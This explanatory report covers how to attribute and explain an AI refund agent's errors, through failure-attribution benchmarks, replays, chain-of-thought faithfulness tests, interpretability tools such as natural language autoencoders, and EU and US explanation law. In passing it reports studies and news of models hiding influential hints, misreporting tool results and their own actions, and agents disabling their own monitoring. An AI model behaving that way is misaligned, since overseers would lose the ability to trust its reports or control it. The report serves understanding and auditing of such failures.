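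The position of the error can also distort a score. According to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in a run, so a tool that tends to pick early steps has an advantage there. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces a set of 486 failures in which the decisive error often comes in the middle or later. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based only on position.

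The TRAJDEBUG set is closest to the shop's situation because 400 of its failures come from τ²-bench, which includes simulated customer service. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in those runs, with a kappa of 0.91, but kappa was only 0.67 on 86 programming failures that were about four times as long. People may therefore be able to label the shop's failures reliably, and the shop could use those labels to test an attribution tool on its own traces.

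The shop should also test whether the tool abstains when a trace doesn't show what caused the failure. Zhu and Pu gave models pairs of traces that looked identical but came from failures with different causes, and instructed them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time. Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time, and never when prompted to rule out the alternatives first. For natural failures this hard to diagnose, it is best to treat a tool's answer as a suggestion for which step to replay first.

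### Why a complete trace may not be enough

Early errors are hard to find because nothing looks wrong at the time. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents under one coordinator, the tested method found the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A poor plan can look reasonable until the searches based on it fail, but a web page that contradicts the agent's answer is an obvious clue.

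A failure may also have more than one cause. Suppose the order database had wrongly listed the kettle as delivered 21 days ago, and the policy search had also returned the expired 60-day rule. If an operator corrected only the date, the agent would see a delivery 41 days ago and a 60-day limit, so it could still pay the refund. If the operator corrected only the policy, the agent would see a delivery 21 days ago and a 30-day limit, so it should pay. After testing each correction separately, the operator could wrongly conclude that neither fault caused the refund. Replays with both corrections would show that the refund depends on the combination of faults.

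In other cases, correcting any one of several faults would prevent the failure. Suppose the shop had a second agent whose job was to check refunds against the 30-day limit, and it approved this one. Either better retrieval or a proper check would have stopped the payment. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, which here is the policy search. Chen and colleagues choose the checker's approval if the checker was responsible for catching the error, because the run could still have recovered until then. Both answers are defensible, and the shop may need to fix both faults.

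Some failures don't recur on replay. If a wrong refund happens on 2% of replays, there is a 67% chance that it won't happen in any of 20 unchanged replays. The operator then can't tell whether a correction works, because the error was already too rare to measure with that many replays. The provider may also have changed or retired the model since the failure.

So far, replay has helped automated attribution only a little. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun suspect steps and test changes, it identified the correct step in 33.3% of the 220 failures, up from 30.3%, or about seven more failures. When the method didn't have the correct answers to the tasks, its accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. The method reruns only the candidate steps it found by reading the trace, so it can't confirm a cause it has overlooked.

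A trace records what the model received and what it did, but not why it chose that action. Replays can show that the expired paragraph made the refund more likely, but they don't show whether the model overlooked the expiry date, treated the 60-day rule as an exception that applied to this order, or favored the more generous of two rules. Any of these could produce 6 wrong calls in 20. Further replays, for example with a more prominent expiry date, could narrow this down. The trace may also include reasoning that the model wrote before the call, but that text is another output and may not describe what determined the choice.

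## Whether an agent's stated reasons and internal states explain its actions

Replaying the kettle refund showed that an expired 60-day rule made the payment more likely, but not how the agent used that rule. Staff can look for the reason in any reasoning the agent wrote out before it paid, or ask it afterwards why it paid. Researchers with access to the model can also measure its internal activity as it chooses.

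An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the action. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, if an agent refunds a customer and says the Christmas offer covers the order, that explanation is unfaithful if the agent would have given the refund without the offer.

| Source | What would make it faithful | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | It mentions whatever changed the choice, and the choice depends on it | Plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes |
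| Account given afterwards | It matches the trace, and the reason it gives made a difference | Compare it with the trace, or change the stated reason and run the agent again |
| Measurement of internal activity | The internal state it identifies helped to produce the action | Change that state inside the model and see whether the action changes as predicted |

### The hint experiment

Researchers often call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought. The usual test of its faithfulness is to plant a cue that shouldn't affect the answer but does. With the refund agent, it could go like this:

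1. Take an invalid claim, such as one for a kettle delivered 41 days ago. Run the agent on it many times without letting it pay, and record how often it tries to issue the refund.
2. Add a cue to the order record, such as a note that reads "expected outcome: refund", and repeat the runs.
3. Check whether refunds have become more common. If they have, the note affected the decision.
4. Read the reasoning in the runs that ended in a refund, and count how many mention the note as a reason.

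Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this kind of test to reasoning models, using hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites this result as a reason to compare what agents write with what they do.

A low figure means that the reasoning leaves out something that mattered. It doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning is false.

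The count in step 4 also needs a correction, because an inconsistent agent sometimes gives the wrong answer without any cue. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 10% of runs without the note and 60% with it. If the note never prevents a refund, it caused 50 of every 60 refunds issued in runs with the note. An agent that reported its reasons perfectly faithfully would then mention the note in about 83% of those refunds.

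Results also depend on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without extended reasoning. That test used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the cue's location matters too. An agent that acknowledges a suggestion in a customer's message may therefore not acknowledge one in a tool result.

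### Reasoning before a tool call

Agents often write a plan or a short reason before they call a tool. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that this text may be a plausible justification that did not determine the outcome.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that the agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The refund agent might write that the kettle arrived 41 days ago and that the limit is 30 days, then conclude that the claim is valid and pay it. Its stated decision would correctly predict the payment, even though the facts in its reasoning supported refusing the claim. The study also warns that the measured size of such a gap depends on how researchers extract a conclusion from free text.

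*Mind the GAP* describes a simple check for a similar mismatch. The check flags runs in which the agent acknowledges a risk in its reasoning but still makes a forbidden tool call. It searches for set phrases, so it misses risks that the model words differently, and it works only if the model's reasoning is visible.

### When the model needs its written reasoning

Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the reasoning by interfering with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in several ways, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists:

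- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake. If the model was relying on the reasoning, its answer should often change.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, it did not depend on what the reasoning said.

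Models varied greatly by task. They relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

This variation is the main reason the hint experiments don't justify dismissing written reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can easily omit the hint. But if a customer returns 3 of 14 items bought with two overlapping discounts, the model may need to write down intermediate results to work out the refund, and staff can then check them. The evaluation organisation METR argued in August 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it fails a strict test of faithfulness.

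An operator can also make the agent depend on what it writes. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' answers followed an intermediate structure, such as a completed checklist. Models could bypass the structure when it was only part of the text, but the gap between the structure and the answer nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets when they had to pass the structure to a tool.

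The shop could use this by having the agent enter the delivery date and the refund limit, then having ordinary code compare them. Staff would know exactly how those two values led to the decision, but not why the agent entered a limit of 60 days instead of 30.

Hard tasks may provide less protection as models improve, because a newer model may be able to do a calculation without writing it down when its predecessor could not. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026).

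### Accounts given afterwards

If staff ask the agent why it refunded the kettle, it generates an answer from the context, as it would for any other question. If the conversation has since been compacted, or the provider has replaced the model, the system answering lacks some of the original information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

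An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasons, because the trace records the tool calls. Some agents misreported their actions in the business tasks that Li and colleagues ran. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had falsely denied what it had done, and the company had no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

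A model can also misreport what a tool returned. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The answer was correct, but a user would have wrongly believed that the tool had confirmed it.

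Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes too. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for written reasoning, and it works equally well for explanations given after the action. If the refund agent's stated reason is the 60-day rule, deleting the rule should make refunds rarer, as it did in the replays. If the stated reason is the customer's politeness, the operator can reword the message in a neutral tone and run the agent again.

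In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples new responses after each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The cause was a line in the system prompt that told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

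They then trained models to read their own earlier conversations and predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. Training substantially improved these predictions, including in hint experiments that were not part of the training. But the results were mixed when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what the shop needs.

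The models' predictions could improve without introspection, because a model could learn which kinds of edits usually matter, much as an outside observer could. The improvement also may not carry over to other settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points in hint experiments but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own states. Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an October 2025 paper with evidence of introspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise this work as showing that models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. Naming an inserted concept is a much simpler task than identifying which of several policy paragraphs led to a refund.

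A single explanation also proves little, because an agent may give a different reason the next time. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends that tests of faithfulness allow for this variation. It also notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's performance on the task, so it is safer to ask after the run. For the shop, such an explanation is most useful as a suggestion for what to change in the next replay.

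### Attribution graphs

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph estimates which features contributed to which others and, through them, to the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2025, in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step and used it to reach its answer, because the explanation predicted the result of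 an experiment that could have failed.

To find the features, researchers train a replacement model to imitate the original using parts that are easier to interpret, then draw the graph from the replacement. The replacement may work differently from the original, since two different mechanisms can produce the same output. Changing features and observing the original model's answer reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the features still come from the replacement.

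Each graph also took a lot of human work and covers one output to one prompt. A refund run contains several model calls, and each call produces many tokens. Someone would have to decide which tokens to investigate before drawing a graph.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in English. One modified copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second modified copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original.

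Researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activations)

The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score measures how much of the activations the text preserves, not how much of the models' behavior the NLAs explain. Each NLA also reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

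In the rigged calculator case, the NLA text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. The text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the suggestion that the model had worked out its answer before the tool call. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active then, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's 492 did.

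That case is the closest these methods have come to explaining an agent's error. The NLA quickly provided a hypothesis, which the slower graph then tested.

NLAs can also reveal information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, among other things. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. In another test, they gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the NLA descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results of this test varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing NLAs.

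### Whether the translations are explanations

NLA text can be wrong, and it sometimes includes quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text the model had read, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking".

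It is unclear whether more training makes these errors worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour with longer training but contained more unsupported details. Chen tested other models and proposes a different training method that limits the problem.

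Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, and that NLA training rewards only the identification. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that reconstructing activations closely may not be enough to reproduce the associated behaviour.

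Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the described states affect behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

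In the most direct test of NLAs as explanations, Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave it the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools for reading the other model's activations, including an NLA. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies. The NLA text nearly always mentioned both the edited element and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

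The study excluded methods that change a model's activations, so it doesn't apply to the Dallas experiment. It tested two open models, mostly on ordinary chats.

NLAs have done better at a different task. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether an auditor could find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Themes are more useful for finding a motive that drives dozens of odd behaviours than for working out why an agent made one particular decision.

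More training may not close this gap. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA text could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### Why long runs are difficult

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per description, describing every position in a 50,000-token run would take 15 million tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts.

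Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text before describing them, so that fewer descriptions were needed. This helped detect invented results, which usually filled a whole passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was most visible at a single point. If the refund agent's choice depends on how it reads one date, averaging could hide that dependence.

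Internal measurements also cover only the model itself. In the kettle run, a perfect account of the model's activity could explain why it chose the expired 60-day rule, but not why that rule was still in the shop's index. Most operators can't make these measurements because they use the model through an API that doesn't provide its activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including agents' actions and long chains of thought.

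Anthropic made a similar change. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of recent incidents often depend on determining what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of the context drove its decision. The team already uses translations of activations in its monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

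Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. He reports that with ordinary improvements to an image model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to trace how millions of them produced one decision.

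### Why input attribution fits agents poorly

Older methods of explaining AI decisions, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They suit a model that calculates a credit score from income, debts and age. LIME changes the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is an input's effect on the prediction when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

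Suppose an operator applies SHAP to the refund step and gets these refund rates for the invalid claim:

| | Without the expired rule | With the expired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 2% | 20% |
| Customer pleads for a refund | 6% | 40% |

The expired rule adds 18 points with a neutral message and 34 with a plea, so its Shapley value is the average, 26 points. The plea adds 4 points without the rule and 20 with it, so its Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to the full 38-point rise from 2% to 40%.

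This is a reasonable summary of one step, but an agent's run has several steps, and its inputs are not fixed in advance. The expired rule was in the context only because the agent had searched for the policy in the previous round. With different search terms, it might not have retrieved that paragraph. SHAP would assign 26 points to the paragraph and none to the search that found it.

Applying the method to the whole run causes other problems. If the operator removes the delivery date from the order record, the agent may look it up elsewhere or ask the customer, so the operator can no longer compare the new run with the old one step by step. The operator also has to choose one number to explain. Explaining the final refund, an obvious choice, would not account for an unnecessary lookup or a skipped policy check earlier in the run.

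The number of combinations doubles with each added piece of context, so 20 pieces give 2²⁰, or about a million. Because the agent is inconsistent, each combination needs repeated runs, and 20 runs of each would add up to about 21 million runs. Practical versions of SHAP test only a sample of combinations, but they still have to separate each input's effect from ordinary variation between runs. If the pieces are single words, many of the altered texts will be nonsense that no customer would write.

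Meaningful edits avoid some of these problems. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The edited program did the same thing, so the names had caused the error. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2, but most investigations covered single responses. With an agent, each repetition can be a run of many steps, and someone still has to think of the right edit.

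## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Rerunning an agent with edited inputs can tell its operator what influenced a decision, but a customer whose refund the shop has just refused needs a different kind of explanation. It should give the facts the shop used, the rule it applied, what would have changed the result and a way to contest it. For the kettle that arrived 41 days ago, the message could read:

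> Our records show that your kettle arrived on May 2 and that you asked for a refund on June 12, 41 days later. We give refunds within 30 days of delivery, so a request by June 1 would have qualified. If the delivery date is wrong, you can reply to this message and a member of staff will check it.

A customer who received the parcel on May 20 can dispute the date, and one who bought the kettle under a special offer can dispute the rule. A list of the agent's tool calls would not help either customer. It also helps a loan applicant to know what would have changed the result. If the bank would have lent to someone with €200 less in monthly debt payments, the applicant can pay off a debt and apply again.

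### Justification and causal account

The message about the kettle is a justification because it shows that the decision fits the facts and the policy. A causal account identifies what made the agent decide as it did. If the agent refused the claim because an old note in its memory described the customer as troublesome, the 30-day rule would still justify the refusal, but it wouldn't be the cause. A decision may also have a cause that doesn't justify it, such as a random draw of 0.70.

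Staff can check a justification by comparing the order record with the policy, without involving the agent. To check a causal account, they have to run the agent repeatedly with one fact changed, because the agent's stated reasons may not be what caused the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany showed that the most popular technical explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong.

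A justification is usually enough for a single late claim, but not if the shop applies its rule unevenly. Suppose the agent overlooks the 30-day limit for half of late claims from customers with local names but only a tenth of those from customers with foreign names. Every refusal would have a valid justification, so nobody reading refusals one at a time would notice the discrimination. To detect it, the shop would have to compare many cases or rerun the same case with only the name changed.

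### When the same case gets two answers

Suppose the shop refunds faulty items unless the customer damaged them. A customer reports that a kettle stopped working after five days and sends a photo showing a dent in the base. The agent refuses the refund and says the dent suggests that the customer dropped the kettle. The customer complains, so staff rerun the case 20 times from the same records with payments disabled. The agent refuses 14 times and approves 6.

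The dent was in the photo in all 20 runs, so it can't explain why a particular run ended in refusal instead of approval. The agent blamed the customer in the 14 refusals and the delivery company in the 6 approvals, but this only describes the difference, because the same photo, policy and instructions led to both conclusions.

The dent may still explain why refusals are so common. If staff substitute a photo of an undamaged kettle and the agent refuses only once in 20 runs, the dent makes a refusal much more likely. But whether this customer was refused or approved was a matter of chance.

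Comparing the traces of the approvals and refusals sometimes helps explain why they differ. If the agent retrieved a policy paragraph on transport damage in all six approvals and in none of the refusals, the search probably explains the different decisions, and the shop can supply that paragraph every time.

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. Its 95% confidence interval is 46% to 88%. An agent equally likely to approve or refuse would produce a split at least this uneven in about 12% of sets of twenty runs.

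### What the shop can do about a split

The shop could tell the customer about the split, which is honest and shows that an appeal is worth making. But it doesn't explain why this customer should lose $40 when another with the same dent would get a refund. It also rewards persistence if customers can resubmit a claim, since 83% of those in this position would get at least one approval within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Using the majority decision from five runs would reduce the problem, but would still approve this claim 16% of the time.

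When the policy is precise, applying it as a fixed rule means that the reason justifying a decision is also the reason it was made. If ordinary code applies the 30-day limit, then, given the delivery date the agent found, the limit both justifies the refusal and explains what caused it.

The dent is harder to handle with a rule. A rule that refused every claim with visible damage would also refuse customers whose kettles arrived dented. If the rule depends on whether the dent happened in transit, the agent's runs may split 14 to 6 on that question instead. But they would then disagree about one stated fact, and the customer can respond with a photo of the crushed box.

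The shop could also have a person decide split cases. That gives the customer someone who can listen to new evidence and take responsibility for the answer. But the shop has to find the split cases first, and comparing three runs of each request would miss this one 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), because all three would agree. Reviewers may defer to the agent, so they should see the photo and the policy before its answers.

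This shop would probably do best to use a fixed rule for dates and amounts and have staff decide damage claims on which runs disagree. A person should also review any refusal that a customer contests, whether or not the shop has detected a disagreement between runs. If it has detected one, it should tell the customer, because the disagreement is evidence that the refusal may be wrong.

### What the law requires

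A $40 refund falls outside most laws on explaining decisions. A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications in both the EU and the US has to consider four of them:

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
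| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | On request, a clear explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a significant decision based on a listed high-risk AI system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
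| US Regulation B | Applicants whose request for credit the lender refuses | Specific principal reasons |

The leading case on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian court that referred the case pointed out that the information the customer received indicated very good credit, although the assessment had found the opposite. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such customers have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A plausible justification that doesn't match how the system used the data would therefore probably not be enough.

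Giving the customer the agent's trace would not be enough either. According to the judgment, neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The bank would still need the trace to write an accurate explanation, and it might have to show parts of the trace to the authorities. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

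The same press release suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This suits a scoring formula that always gives the same result for the same data. But if an agent refuses a loan in 14 of 20 runs, the applicant could have got a different result with the same data. The bank could say that refusals drop to 2 in 20 if the applicant's monthly debt payments are €200 lower. It is unclear whether a court would accept that explanation, because the case did not involve a system whose results vary between runs.

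The GDPR rule on automated decisions may still apply when an employee approves the agent's decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in an earlier case because another company drew "strongly" on it.

The European Union's credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has a broader scope because automated processing only has to be part of the assessment. SmarterArticles attributes this distinction to the scholar Łukasz Górski. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from November 20, 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Lenders must also document their assessment procedures and the information they used. Traces can help with the documentation, but a raw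 trace is hardly a "clear and comprehensible explanation".

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to the organisation that uses the system, here the bank. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, limits the right to an explanation to cases that other EU law does not cover, so many loan applicants may have to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive instead. The Commission has said that the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents. A trace can show which parts of the procedure the agent carried out, but the bank would have to turn it into a clear explanation. If an employee made the final decision, the agent's trace would not contain the employee's reasons.

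It is uncertain when people can start using this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date and did not postpone Article 86, so formally the article already applies. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply from December 2, 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses listed in Annex III. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

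The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It may be hard to tell whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change.

In the US, Regulation B applies whether a person or a computer refuses credit. Its central requirement, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, is that the lender must either give its specific reasons in writing or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If they ask, the lender has 30 days to answer. According to a passage quoted on BankersOnline, citing internal policy or a failed credit score is not enough.

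The reasons can still be brief. Guidance from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A trace does not replace this notice, though it can help the bank identify the reasons. In a split case, the bank could use reruns to find and name the factors that most increase the refusal rate, but the applicant would not learn that the agent had approved the same application in 6 of 20 runs.

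### Whether people meet the same standard

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is automated, whereas Regulation B treats human and automated refusals alike. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which approach is fairer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often expect more transparency from algorithms than people can provide. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022).

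There is good evidence that human decisions are inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while executives had expected about 10%.

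Those studies compare different people, but the 20 reruns are more like asking one person the same question repeatedly. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 fingerprint examiners compare some of the same prints again about seven months later. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints matched or did not match. Two randomly chosen reruns of the dented kettle case would agree only 56% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the agent, since the kettle is a single difficult case and the prints included easy ones.

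People's explanations can be unfaithful too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

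This evidence makes it unreasonable to reject an agent merely because it is imperfect. But it doesn't show that human performance is good enough, since the asylum study treats the gap between judges as an injustice to correct. There are also reasons to expect more from an agent than from a person. A single agent may decide every claim a shop receives, so one fault can affect all of the shop's customers. In the Austrian case, the Court linked the right to an explanation to the "particular risks" of automated processing. An employee can also answer a manager's questions and face consequences for a careless decision, whereas responsibility for an agent has to rest with the company that uses it.

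Agents are also easier to test than employees. A loan officer who sees the same application 20 times will remember it, but staff can run an agent each time with no memory of the earlier runs, and can change one fact to measure its effect. So it is reasonable to require more testing of an agent than of an employee, even if the customer should get the same kind of justification in both cases.

The shop can make the comparison itself by giving the dented kettle case to 20 employees who decide independently. If they split 12 to 8, the policy is probably too vague for people as well, and the shop should rewrite it before blaming the agent. If 19 of the 20 approve the refund, the agent's 14 refusals come from a fault in the agent.
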